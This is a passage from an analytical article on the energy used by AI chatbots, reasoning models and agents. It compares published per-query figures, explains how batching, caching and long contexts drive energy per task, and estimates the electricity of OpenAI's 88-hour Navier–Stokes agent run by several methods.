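Altman gave his figure for the average ChatGPT query two months before Google's study, in a blog post that Willison (2025) quoted on 10 June. Altman compared it with running an oven for a little over a second, but didn't say which equipment he had counted or whether OpenAI had measured or estimated the figure. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* adds that he didn't specify the model or the length of the query. It concludes that the figure gives an order of magnitude but can't support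 comparisons with other models.

It is tempting to conclude that Gemini uses about 30% less energy than ChatGPT. A few calculations show why that doesn't follow:

- If Altman counted only the chips, Google's factor of 1.7 would raise his figure to about 0.58 watt-hours, more than double Google's.
- If he meant a mean, and ChatGPT's mean is 1.8 times its median as in Oviedo's simulation, the median would be about 0.19, which is lower than Google's.
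- If Google's machines ran in a data centre with the survey's average PUE of 1.54, the Gemini prompt would use 0.22 × 1.54, or 0.34 watt-hours, the same as Altman's figure.

Any of these differences could be real, or several at once. To rank the two chatbots, we would need to know what Altman counted and what people were asking each one.

### Other disclosures since

Companies have published little else. Earth911 reported in March 2026 that only OpenAI and Google had disclosed energy per query. Anthropic, Microsoft Copilot, xAI's Grok, Perplexity and Apple were among those it listed as not having done so. In late September, Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) found that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Google's figure still dates from May 2025.

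In July 2025, the French company Mistral published an externally reviewed life-cycle assessment. It attributes 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent and 45 millilitres of water to a 400-token answer from its Mistral Large 2 model. Hugging Face notes that Mistral didn't report the energy used. The emissions figure gives only a rough idea of that energy, because 1.14 grams would correspond to about 12 watt-hours at one of Google's two emissions rates and about 3.3 at the other, and a life-cycle figure also includes emissions from making the equipment.

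Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, estimated 0.31 watt-hours by simulating openly available models on Nvidia servers, using published speeds. They didn't measure Copilot, and the figure isn't a disclosure from Microsoft. It covers the whole server and the PUE but leaves out idle capacity and networks. Applying their factor of 1.31 would raise it to about 0.41 watt-hours.

Ostrovsky's estimate, published by Epoch AI in July 2026, is higher again, at 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the increase from Epoch AI's earlier 0.3 watt-hours doesn't show that chatbots have become less efficient.

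### The boundary around the 88-hour run

The same formula applies to OpenAI's run. If the chips doing inference averaged 1 megawatt, they would have used 88 megawatt-hours over the whole period. The same work on the same chips would total about 151 megawatt-hours if the other equipment used energy in the same proportions as at Google, or about 213 with the survey's average PUE instead of Google's.

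The proportions would probably differ. OpenAI's agents ran code, which often uses ordinary processors, so the host's share could be higher than for a chatbot that only writes text. The idle share is harder to guess, because a research project doesn't need machines in reserve for a sudden rush of customers, but agents that wait for a program to finish may leave chips loaded but underused unless other agents fill the gaps. Traffic between chips and between agents could also give the network a larger share than it has for a chatbot. The researchers' own laptops use too little energy to matter much at this scale.

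The right PUE depends on the purpose too. Elsworth and colleagues used an annual average for all of Google's data centres, so that a model tested in winter wouldn't appear more efficient than one tested in summer. That makes sense for comparing models, but to find out how much electricity this run used, we would need the PUE of the buildings where it took place, during the first days of September.

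## Why energy per task varies so widely

Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours describes a short question to a chatbot. Researchers who study agents report figures hundreds or thousands of times higher, and differences in the equipment counted explain only a small part of that gap. The rest comes from two quantities that multiply:

energy per task = tokens per task × energy per token

A task that needs 100 times as many tokens, at 10 times the energy per token, uses 1,000 times as much energy. This multiplication is a simplification, because reading a token usually takes less energy than writing one, and rereading a stored token takes even less.

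### Reading, writing and storing

A language model first processes the whole input, many tokens at once, in a stage called prefill. It then writes its answer in a stage called decode, one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Decode makes poor use of the chips because, for every new token, they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a server with two Nvidia chips running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. When the model worked on one maths problem at a time, each chip drew only about 420 of a possible 600 watts. Capping each chip at 400 watts didn't slow the model, which is consistent with the chips mostly waiting for memory.

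Epoch AI's February 2025 estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT question allows for this waiting. It assumes a 500-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Each token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the answer takes 100 trillion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second at its peak, so it would need about a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 10% of their peak when they serve users, which raises the time to one second and multiplies the energy by ten.

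A key-value cache stores the model's intermediate results for every token it has processed, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again to write each new word. If the operator keeps the cache between requests, the model can also skip most of the prefill when the next request starts with the same text.

Agents benefit a lot from reusing the cache because they send nearly the same text again and again. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found that cache reuse cut agents' prefill time by 60% on average. It also let a busy server handle 5.6 times as many agent requests, because long prefills had been holding up the decoding of other requests. The gain for an ordinary chatbot was only 3%.

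### Sharing a chip

Batching means serving several requests at once. Since the chips have to fetch the parameters for every step anyway, they can use each fetch to write one token for every request in the batch.

Suppose a server draws 1,000 watts and needs 20 milliseconds to fetch the model's parameters. It must also fetch each request's own cache, which takes 0.2 milliseconds for a short conversation and 10 milliseconds for one that is 50 times as long. With 10 short conversations, a step takes 20 + (10 × 0.2), or 22 milliseconds, and produces 10 tokens. That is 22 joules for 10 tokens, or 2.2 joules each. (A joule is one watt for one second, and a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.)

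| Requests sharing the server | Joules per token, short conversations | Joules per token, long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 30 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 10.2 |

For short conversations, serving 100 requests at once instead of 1 cuts the energy per token by a factor of 50. For long conversations, it cuts the energy by a factor of only about 3, because each request has a large cache that the others can't use. Long caches also fill the memory, so there may not be room for 100 of them. In this example, a token in a long conversation uses 1.5 times as much energy as one in a short conversation when the server has one user, and 25 times as much when it is handling 100 requests.

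Measurements by Luo and colleagues show the same pattern. Their server used 2.96 joules per output token when chat requests arrived once a second, but 0.92 at 16 requests a second, because its power rose by only 16% while its output rose 3.7-fold. Even at one request a second, several requests overlapped. When the server worked on one maths problem at a time, each token took about 29.8 joules, 32 times as much as at the busiest setting.

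Laboratory tests that run one request at a time can greatly overstate the energy a commercial service uses. Epoch AI gives the example of BLOOM, a model comparable in size to GPT-4o. BLOOM used about 4 watt-hours per query on a research cluster that had little traffic and didn't process requests in batches. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that prominent public figures based on such conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20.

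During the 88-hour run, OpenAI had thousands of agents working at once, so it had plenty of requests to batch. But the agents probably had long contexts, which would have limited the gain from batching.

### The cost of a long context

Epoch AI estimated that adding 10,000 tokens of input, about the length of a long magazine article, raises the energy for a GPT-4o question from 0.3 to 2.5 watt-hours. Adding 100,000 tokens raises it to almost 40. That is ten times as much input but about 18 times as much added energy, because a standard model compares each token with every token before it, which makes about 50 million pairs for 10,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. Epoch AI noted that better algorithms could greatly reduce the energy needed for long inputs, and that an uploaded document uses this energy once, not with every later message.

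An agent's context grows as it works, because it adds the result of each action to its input before deciding on the next. If an agent starts with 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, it reads a total of 65,000 tokens over 10 steps and 5.15 million over 100, which is 79 times as many. Only 101,000 of the 5.15 million tokens are new, though, and the other 98% can come from the cache. If a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one, caching cuts the energy for reading by a factor of 8.5.

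Real agents behave much like this. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads, and only 0.4% were output.

Hausfather had exact token counts but had to estimate the energy. Anthropic hasn't published how much energy a cache read uses, so he assumed 10% of the energy for fresh input, the same ratio as their prices, and also tried 1% and 25%. Using three published methods, he estimated a total of about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. That is roughly 150 watt-hours per prompt, or 600 times the figure for an ordinary chatbot question.

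Simon Couch had made a similar calculation in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), also separating fresh, cached and output tokens. His median session used about 41 watt-hours over 24 model calls, while Hausfather's used about 600 watt-hours over more than a hundred. Hausfather attributes the difference to how the two men work rather than to an error by either, and describes himself as an unusually heavy user.

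### Reasoning

A chatbot's answer might have 500 tokens. A reasoning model might write 10,000 before it answers the same question. If an agent calls that model 20 times, it writes 200,000 tokens, and four such agents working in parallel write 800,000. If all four fail and start again, the total is 1.6 million, or 3,200 times the chatbot's answer. At Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per 500 tokens, this would take 960 watt-hours, not counting the energy used to process input. The 130 billion output tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes equal 260 million 500-token answers.

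The best-known measurements of the energy used by reasoning come from the AI Energy Score project, led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce. The researchers ran 40 open models on the same hardware with the same 1,000 prompts, which ranged from simple factual questions to harder maths problems. On average, models with reasoning used 30 times as much energy as models that lacked it or had it turned off (Metz and Bass, 2025, *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*).

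Models vary widely around that average. A slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1 used 50 watt-hours for the 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 with it on, about 150 times as much. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models went from about 18 watt-hours to 9,462, more than 500 times as much. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 5,313 watt-hours on its low setting and 8,504 on its high one, only 1.6 times as much, but both settings involve reasoning.

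Model size is a poor predictor of energy use once reasoning is on. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, SmolLM3-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, and the Phi 4 model, with 14 billion, used almost exactly the same energy with reasoning off. With reasoning on, SmolLM3-3B used 12,791 watt-hours, a third more than the Phi 4 model, presumably because it generated much more text.

Luo and colleagues found a far smaller effect. Turning on reasoning raised energy per problem by 76% on questions from a difficult American maths competition and by 21% on an easier set. Energy per token barely changed, so the increase came almost entirely from longer answers.

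These results are compatible because the tasks differed. On a hard problem, a model has to write out its working whether reasoning is on or off. With reasoning off, Luo's model still wrote about 6,000 tokens on a typical competition problem, because it put its working into the answer. AI Energy Score included easier questions, such as who won a particular Super Bowl, which a model can answer in a few words if it doesn't reason first. A reasoning model that writes several pages about a Super Bowl uses hundreds of times as much energy as one that just names the team.

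### Agents

In July 2026, the news article *Advanced AI uses 136.5 times more electricity than standard chatbots, study warns* (Lee, 2026) reported that a complex request to an AI agent takes an average of 348.41 watt-hours. The figure comes from a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). It is the highest of four results, each for a different combination of model and method, and not an average over agents in general.

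Kim and colleagues gave agents questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, and used one of two methods. In Reflexion, the agent reviews its failed attempts and tries again. In LATS, it explores many branches of reasoning and follows the promising ones. Dividing the energy per question by the accuracy gives the energy per correct answer.

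| Model and method | Accuracy | Watt-hours per question | Watt-hours per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, LATS | 80% | 22.76 | 28 |
| 8 billion, Reflexion | 38% | 41.53 | 109 |
| 70 billion, LATS | 82% | 158.48 | 193 |
| 70 billion, Reflexion | 67% | 348.41 | 520 |

The configuration in the headlines used 15 times as much energy per question as the small model with LATS and was less accurate. Kim and colleagues had picked the most accurate setting of each method, which raises energy use because each further gain in accuracy takes more work. An early four-point gain in Reflexion's accuracy took about 9 more seconds, while a later gain of the same size took another 270 seconds.

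The comparison with chatbots is also uneven because the chatbot figures, 0.32 watt-hours for the small model and 2.55 for the large one, come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not from the same Wikipedia questions. The ratio of 136.5 therefore reflects both the use of an agent and the harder tasks.

Kim and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because they count only the graphics chips and partly because today's leading models are much larger than Llama. The chips used 55% to 59% of the server's power in Luo's tests, so counting the whole server might multiply the estimates by about 1.8. But Kim and colleagues also left out batching across requests, which lowers the energy per task and probably matters more. When they ran a simpler kind of agent on many Wikipedia questions at once, the server handled 25 times as many questions per second as when it took them one at a time.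 Much of that gain came from using time the chips would otherwise have spent waiting for Wikipedia.

The same paper's tests of busy servers suggest a much smaller gap between agents and chatbots. The server could sustain 6.4 chatbot requests a second, compared with 2.6 requests to the simpler agent when it answered Wikipedia questions and 1.2 when it shopped on a test website. If the chips drew similar power in each case, an agent request used about 2.5 to 5 times as much energy as a chatbot request. The paper's results can therefore support a ratio of 2.5 or 136.5, depending on the agent and how busy the server is.

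Luo and colleagues measured a longer kind of task by having Qwen3.8-27B fix 50 problems in real software, one after another. The average task took about 35 minutes and used 830 watt-hours for the whole server. It used 63 times as much energy per output token as the busy chat server. Working on one maths problem at a time already accounts for a factor of 32, so growing contexts and pauses for tools seem to have added only another factor of 2. While the agent ran a test or a command, the chips' combined power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the server's ordinary processors kept working.

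*Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) estimates the energy used by several agents working together. Sending text between them takes very little, and most of the energy often goes into processing the context that builds up. In a test on computer infrastructure problems, larger groups of agents didn't necessarily solve more, so the energy per solved problem could rise substantially. The estimate doesn't include cache reuse, which would reduce the energy needed to process context.

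Few measurements of this kind exist so far. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review published in November, describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored and warns that measuring only the main model call may miss much of the total.

### The Vals estimates

*Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) is the widest comparison of agent tasks so far. It estimates the energy that 16 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used on the same 2,157 tasks from finance, coding, healthcare and law. Vals AI, a company that tests models, had already assembled the tasks. Estimates for the full set range from 23.8 kilowatt-hours for Ling 3.0 Flash to 1,800 kilowatt-hours for Qwen3.8 Max. The averages per task are about 11 and 834 watt-hours, a 76-fold difference.

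Among the top-scoring models, higher energy use came with little extra accuracy. Kimi K3 had the best score, 57%, and used about 790 watt-hours per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about four points lower and used about 65 watt-hours per task.

Fowler and colleagues estimated these models' energy use without measuring it directly. They fed token counts and parameter counts into EcoLogits, a software library that estimates energy from assumptions about the hardware, and they counted only output tokens. For work like Hausfather's, this would leave out most of the energy. Even if writing a token took five times as much energy as reading a fresh one, and reading a cached one took a tenth as much as reading a fresh one, output would account for only about 13% of his total. The Vals tasks may involve less rereading than his, but a model that reads a lot and writes little will still look better in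 this comparison than it should.

Fowler and colleagues also found that price is a poor proxy for energy. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs nearly 15 times less than Kimi K3 per output token and about 6 times less per task. They describe the two models' energy footprints as roughly the same, but their totals are 1.7 megawatt-hours for Kimi K3 and 0.46 or 0.87 for V4 Pro, depending on the version. A nearly 15-fold difference in price per token therefore corresponds to only a two- to fourfold difference in energy. Price and energy can differ this much because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them per task, and companies sometimes sell tokens at a steep discount to win customers.

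### A few tasks use most of the energy

If the number of calls, the tokens per call and the energy per token each vary tenfold, energy per task can vary a thousandfold. Multiplying factors in this way tends to produce a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. Here is an invented set of 1,000 tasks:

| Kind of task | Number | Watt-hours each | Total watt-hours |
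|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 900 | 0.3 | 270 |
| Reasoning problem | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Agent session | 9 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Large project with many agents | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The median is 0.3 watt-hours. The mean is 5,070 / 1,000, or about 5.1 watt-hours, which is 17 times the median and more than 990 of the 1,000 tasks each use. The ten largest tasks use 86% of the energy. If the company halved the energy of a short question, it could accurately report that its median had halved, but its total energy use would fall by less than 3%.

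Random sampling can still give a misleading mean. A sample of 100 of these tasks would have a 90% chance of missing the large project, and its mean would then average about 2 watt-hours. If the sample included the project, the mean would be about 32. Finding the largest tasks and measuring them directly is a better way to estimate the total.

Real usage has some of the same features. Hausfather's AI use averaged 3 kilowatt-hours a day but reached 11 on his heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis. As Kim and colleagues raised the limit on how many steps an agent could take, the average time per task levelled off, but the slowest 5% of tasks kept getting slower because a few used every step they were allowed. The extra steps did little to improve accuracy.

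Oviedo and colleagues' simulated chatbot queries used fairly similar amounts of energy, with the middle half falling between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. They estimated that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times as much, because they produce more tokens and each chip can handle fewer of them at once. A median is a reasonable summary of the chatbot queries alone but a poor one of both kinds together.

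### Same work, same boundary

Per-task figures are most useful for comparing models when the models do the same work and the measurements cover the same equipment. AI Energy Score, which is built for such comparisons, runs every model on the same type of chip, an Nvidia H100, and keeps results from other hardware off its official leaderboard. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a similar benchmark that covers reasoning models on the H100 and the newer B200.

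AI Energy Score counts only the energy used by the graphics chips, so it understates what a server uses. This distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute figures. In Luo's tests, the chips' share of the power varied by only a few percentage points across chat, maths and coding, so including the rest of the server would barely change how two models on the same server compare.

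Energy comparisons also need to be between models that do similar work. Among the smallest text-generating models without reasoning, AI Energy Score's highest result is 62 times its lowest. Across the whole leaderboard, the highest is 342,822 times the lowest, but the lowest result comes from a tiny program that only picks a phrase out of a paragraph, so the larger ratio isn't useful for choosing a model that writes text.

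The Vals results can help a company make that choice. On those tasks, switching from Kimi K3 to DeepSeek V4 Flash would save roughly 720 watt-hours per task, by the Vals method, and lower accuracy by about four points. Figures from different studies are much harder to use together, even when they agree. In the Vals results, Fowler and colleagues estimated 834 watt-hours for Qwen3.8 Max, almost the same as the 830 that Luo and colleagues measured for Qwen3.8-27B. But the Vals figure covers the output tokens of Alibaba's largest model on assumed hardware, while Luo's covers a whole server running a much smaller model on one task at a time.

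## Estimating the electricity of the 88-hour run

Outsiders can estimate the run's electricity use from the number of tokens the agents wrote, the hardware they would have needed, or the price of the tokens. The estimates range from about 12 megawatt-hours to more than 3,000, depending on the assumptions. The most likely range seems to be 100 to 1,000 megawatt-hours, about what 10 to 95 American households use in a year.

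Except where noted, the estimates below cover only the inference for the Navier–Stokes problem. They leave out the agents' work on other problems, the 17 hours of formal checking and the training of the model.

### From tokens

The simplest method multiplies the number of output tokens by the energy per token. At 1 kilowatt-hour per million tokens, the calculation is:

130,000 million tokens × 1 kilowatt-hour per million = 130,000 kilowatt-hours, or 130 megawatt-hours

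Over 88 hours, that is an average of about 1.5 megawatts. One kilowatt-hour per million tokens, or 3.6 joules per token, is a round number within the range of published figures, but that range is wide.

Epoch AI estimates that a 500-token answer uses 0.3 watt-hours, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. At that rate, the run would have used 78 megawatt-hours. The estimate assumes GPT-4o running on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Luo and colleagues measured Qwen3.8-27B on the same server under two workloads. Their results convert to about 0.26 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens when the server was busy with chats, and about 16 when it worked on one software problem at a time. At those rates, the run would have used 33 or 2,100 megawatt-hours.

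Most per-token figures come from short answers and may not hold when a model writes at length. An earlier version of *Energy Use of AI Inference*, by Oviedo and colleagues, simulated queries that needed 15 times as many tokens as usual. The median energy rose about 13-fold, from 0.34 to 4.32 watt-hours, so the energy per token fell slightly. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, almost 100 times the length of Epoch AI's answer. Fewer requests can share a chip at that length, which may raise the energy per token.

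### Wickham's figure for Kimi K3

For a low estimate based on current hardware, we can use Wickham's calculation for Kimi K3, one of the leading open models. He wanted to know how much electricity his own coding agents used, and he worked it out in five steps:

1. A server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 12.7 kilowatts at full load.
2. The large cloud companies report PUEs of 1.09 to 1.17. Wickham assumed a less efficient 1.25, which brings the draw to 15.9 kilowatts.
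3. Chips still draw about 30% of their full power when idle, so a server that is 75% busy uses about 10% more energy per token. He raised the draw by 10%, to 17.5 kilowatts.
4. Each chip processes about 6,000 tokens per second, according to a public benchmark called InferenceX. At 75% load, the server processes about 93 billion tokens in a month.
5. In the same month it uses 12,600 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.14 per million tokens.

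Steps 3 and 4 count the extra energy per token of a partly idle server twice. At 75% load, the server should draw less power because its chips are doing less work. If idle chips draw 30% of full power, the server draws 82.5% of 15.9 kilowatts, or 13.1 kilowatts. It then uses about 9,400 kilowatt-hours a month for the same 93 billion tokens, or 0.10 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. That figure already includes the 10% penalty, which comes from dividing 82.5% of the power by 75% of the tokens.

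At 0.14 kilowatt-hours per million, the 88-hour run would have used 18 megawatt-hours. At the corrected 0.10, it would have used 13.

Both figures are probably too low for OpenAI's run. Wickham applied one rate to every token his agents processed, and more than 97% of those were cached input. Writing a token usually takes more energy than reading one, so if the benchmark's 6,000 tokens per second include input, the energy per output token should be higher. Luo and colleagues also measured more than twice the corrected figure on a busy server with a smaller model, although they used different chips. OpenAI describes its internal model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so it may well be larger than Kimi K3.

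### What the agents read

Multiplying the number of output tokens by the energy needed to generate each one leaves out the energy used to process what the agents read. For some kinds of work, this omitted energy is most of the total.

Hausfather's logs in The Climate Brink imply that his agent used about 13 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens, with a range of 5.5 to 26. This figure is his total of about 170 kilowatt-hours divided by the roughly 13 million tokens the agent wrote. If OpenAI's agents had used the same amount of electricity per output token, the run would have used about 1,700 megawatt-hours, with a range of 700 to 3,400.

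OpenAI's agents probably read much less for each token they wrote than Hausfather's agent did. His agent wrote about 900 tokens per model call and reread a context of more than 200,000 tokens each time. That is typical of coding, where an agent makes a small change, runs a test and looks at the result. OpenAI's agents were doing mathematics and wrote 48,000 tokens per message.

For a rough estimate, suppose writing a token takes 50 times as much energy as rereading a cached one, and the agents made one model call per message, each with 200,000 tokens in the cache. Over 2.7 million calls, they would have reread 540 billion tokens, adding about 8% to the energy used for writing. If they made ten calls per message because they kept stopping to run code, they would have reread 5.4 trillion tokens, adding about 83%. At 1 kilowatt-hour per million output tokens, the total would be about 141 megawatt-hours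 in the first case and 238 in the second.

Fresh input, which includes web pages and other agents' messages, would add more energy, and it takes more per token than cached input. OpenAI hasn't published how many model calls the agents made, so processing input could account for a small share of the total energy or most of it.

Hausfather's range is also not fully independent of the other estimates. One of his three methods came from Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, which started from Epoch AI's work on ChatGPT and scaled it down to single tokens. Another, from the tool claude-carbon, inferred energy from Anthropic's prices. Where these methods agree, it may be partly because they share assumptions.

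### From hardware

The second method starts with the chips. Wickham's server draws about 16 kilowatts at full load, including cooling, so each of its eight chips accounts for 2. If every one of the 10,000 agents had a 2-kilowatt chip to itself for 88 hours, the run would have used:

10,000 × 2 kilowatts × 88 hours = 1,760,000 kilowatt-hours, or 1,760 megawatt-hours

If 50 agents shared each chip, OpenAI would have needed only 200 chips and about 35 megawatt-hours.

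OpenAI's figures for tokens, agents and time are at least consistent with one another. Generating 130 billion tokens in 88 hours takes about 410,000 tokens per second, or 41 for each of 10,000 agents, which is an ordinary speed. Adolf cites Apple's tests, in which a new Mac Studio generated about 20 tokens per second with a model of 27 billion parameters. Data-centre chips are faster.

The real speed per agent could have been higher or lower. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes after about 50 hours, and if they wrote nearly all the tokens in the remaining 38, each agent would have averaged about 95 tokens per second. But the 130 billion tokens appear to include work by groups other than the 10,000 agents that found the proof, which would make the rate per agent lower.

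The token count also connects the hardware method to the token method. Energy per token is a chip's power divided by the number of tokens it generates per second, so each assumption about how agents share chips implies an energy per token. The table below assumes 41 tokens per second per agent and 2 kilowatts per chip.

| Agents per chip | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Kilowatt-hours per million tokens | Megawatt-hours for the run |
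|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 41 | 13.5 | 1,760 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 410 | 1.4 | 176 |
| 50 | 200 | 2,050 | 0.27 | 35 |
| 150 | 67 | 6,150 | 0.09 | 12 |

At Wickham's rate of 6,000 tokens per second, fewer than 70 chips, or about nine servers, could have generated everything the agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. According to Axios, OpenAI executives told reporters that they had devoted enormous computing power to the problem, which is hard to reconcile with so few servers.

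Each agent is also unlikely to have had its own chip, because the chip would have spent most of its time waiting. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of customers and knows how to batch requests. However, a very large model with long contexts leaves little memory for sharing, so each chip may have served closer to 10 agents than 150.

The hardware method has one advantage over the token method. A chip's electricity use includes the electricity used for reading, so someone who knew how many chips OpenAI used wouldn't need to know how much the agents read.

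### From price

Based on Willison's calculation, OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. To convert this into energy, we need to know what share of that pays for electricity, and published guesses differ widely.

If the whole $6.5 million had gone on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run would have used 65,000 megawatt-hours. This upper limit is implausibly high, since it implies an average of about 740 megawatts, or 74 kilowatts for each of the 10,000 agents. If electricity made up a quarter of the cost, as Crooked Timber guessed for OpenAI's data centres, the run would have used about 16,000 megawatt-hours, which would still mean nine chips running for every agent.

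Wickham's figures give a much lower result. He paid an average of $0.69 per million tokens for Kimi K3, so his figure of 0.14 kilowatt-hours per million tokens works out to 0.20 kilowatt-hours per dollar. He applied that rate to all his spending on other models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Applying the same rate to the cost of the 88-hour run gives 1,300 megawatt-hours.

The same calculation gives 18 megawatt-hours for the run if we multiply by tokens, and 1,300 if we multiply by dollars. The results differ by a factor of 72 because $50 is 72 times $0.69. Part of the gap comes from comparing a price for output with an average price for mostly cached input, which is much cheaper. The rest depends on whether OpenAI's higher price reflects a model that uses more energy or a larger profit margin. Wickham acknowledges that his method assumes rational pricing, which he calls "probably not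 very reasonable".

Whether he estimated from tokens or dollars mattered much less for his own usage. His agents processed about 6 billion tokens over six months, and he paid $5,871. Estimating from tokens gives about 840 kilowatt-hours, while his published estimate from dollars was about 1,200. Prices are a tolerable guide to electricity use when someone uses many models for similar work, because the errors partly cancel, but a poor guide for a single run with a model that has never had a price.

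It is also unclear what the executives meant when they said that the problem had cost "millions of dollars". If they meant what OpenAI spent on computing, the figure would be useful evidence that the run used thousands of chips. But they may simply have multiplied the number of tokens by a public price, as OpenAI did for its ten results from the summer, in which case the figure adds no information beyond the token count.

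Other guesses about the cost are much higher. The headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* gives a cost of more than $40 million for the run, which would be over $300 per million output tokens, six times Astra's price.

### The o3 estimate and its revision

People have tried to estimate energy use from price before. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3 and reported its scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles that are easy for most people. matejbabis estimated that the most expensive setting used about 1,716 kilowatt-hours per puzzle, a sixth of the electricity an American household uses in a year.

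No one had published the cost of that setting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had disclosed only that the cheaper setting cost $20 per task and that the expensive one used about 172 times as much computing. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about $3,440 per task.

The post then converted dollars into hours of chip time, assuming that an H100 costs $25,000 and lasts two years. On that basis, the chip costs $1.43 per hour and electricity adds about 5.5 cents, for a total of $1.49. At that rate, $3,440 pays for about 2,300 hours. Each hour uses 0.74 kilowatt-hours, including cooling, which gives the total of 1,716 kilowatt-hours. Boris Gamazaychikov, who later co-led the AI Energy Score project, had separately reached a similar conclusion.

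The calculation is easy to follow, but its result is very sensitive to assumptions that have little to do with electricity. If the chips last four years instead of two, an hour of chip time costs about 77 cents, so the same $3,440 pays for nearly twice as many hours and the estimate rises to about 3,300 kilowatt-hours. The estimate rises only because the method holds the total cost fixed, not because a longer-lived chip uses more power. The method also divides what may be a customer's price by an operator's cost. If the $20 included a profit margin, the real number of hours was smaller.

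In spring 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation raised its cost estimate for the expensive setting about tenfold, to around $30,000 per task. OpenAI had released o1-pro, another reasoning model, at a very high price, and the foundation decided that price was a better guide to what o3's preview version would have cost.

By the same method, $30,000 would correspond to about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, nine times the original estimate and more than an American household uses in a year. But the tests had run months earlier, in December, so the electricity they used had not changed. The revision changed only the estimate of what a customer might have paid, which is why an energy figure derived from that estimate can't be treated as a measurement.

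The method gives about half a kilowatt-hour per dollar. At that ratio, the $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes corresponds to about 3,200 megawatt-hours, which would require nearly 50,000 H100 chips running for all 88 hours, or about five for each of the 10,000 agents. If OpenAI actually spent $2 million on computing, the estimate falls to about 1,000 megawatt-hours.

### Estimating closed models from open ones

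Gamazaychikov now runs Sustainable AI Group, which has developed CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), an approach that doesn't start from price. It estimates the energy use of models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which outsiders can use but can't run on their own hardware.

CLEER begins with models that anyone can download. Sustainable AI Group ran more than 20 of them, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, in more than 2,400 tests covering 425 million tokens. To see how energy use and speed changed together, the researchers varied the chips, the number of requests per batch and how they split a model across several chips.

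They then matched each closed model to the open models with the closest observed performance, and projected the closed model's energy use from the power they had measured on the open ones. The result is a range because more than one open model or hardware set-up may fit. Google's Gemini needs a different approach because it runs on Google's own chips, whose energy use outsiders have no tool to measure. For Gemini, CLEER starts from Google's published figure for accelerator energy and adjusts it for each model.

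This seems better than using price, because the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons. CLEER's estimates for the same task also vary widely between models, with the highest more than 30 times the lowest. The companies' more capable models, such as Claude Opus and OpenAI's Sol, used nearly four times as much energy on average as their lighter ones.

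CLEER is still an estimate, and two closed models that perform alike may work quite differently inside. Sustainable AI Group also calibrates CLEER against the few figures that AI companies have disclosed, so agreement between them doesn't independently support CLEER or the figures. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap that he hopes companies that think the estimates are wrong will "come out and prove it with some actual data".

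CLEER can't directly estimate the 88-hour run, because the method relies on observing a model and nobody outside OpenAI could use this one. An analyst could substitute GPT-6 Astra, but the internal model may be much larger. At 1 kilowatt-hour per million tokens, the run would use 130 megawatt-hours. If the internal model used four times as much energy per token, the run would use 520. CLEER's typical agent session also comes from coding, so an estimate based on it would assume the same heavy rereading as in Hausfather's logs.

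### Charpenay's 1,000 tonnes

The best-known estimate of the run's footprint is for carbon emissions, not electricity use. Victor Charpenay, a researcher at the French engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne, put it at 1,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in the French edition of The Conversation on 12 November 2026. The abstract on Tolerance.ca gives this figure only as an order of magnitude.

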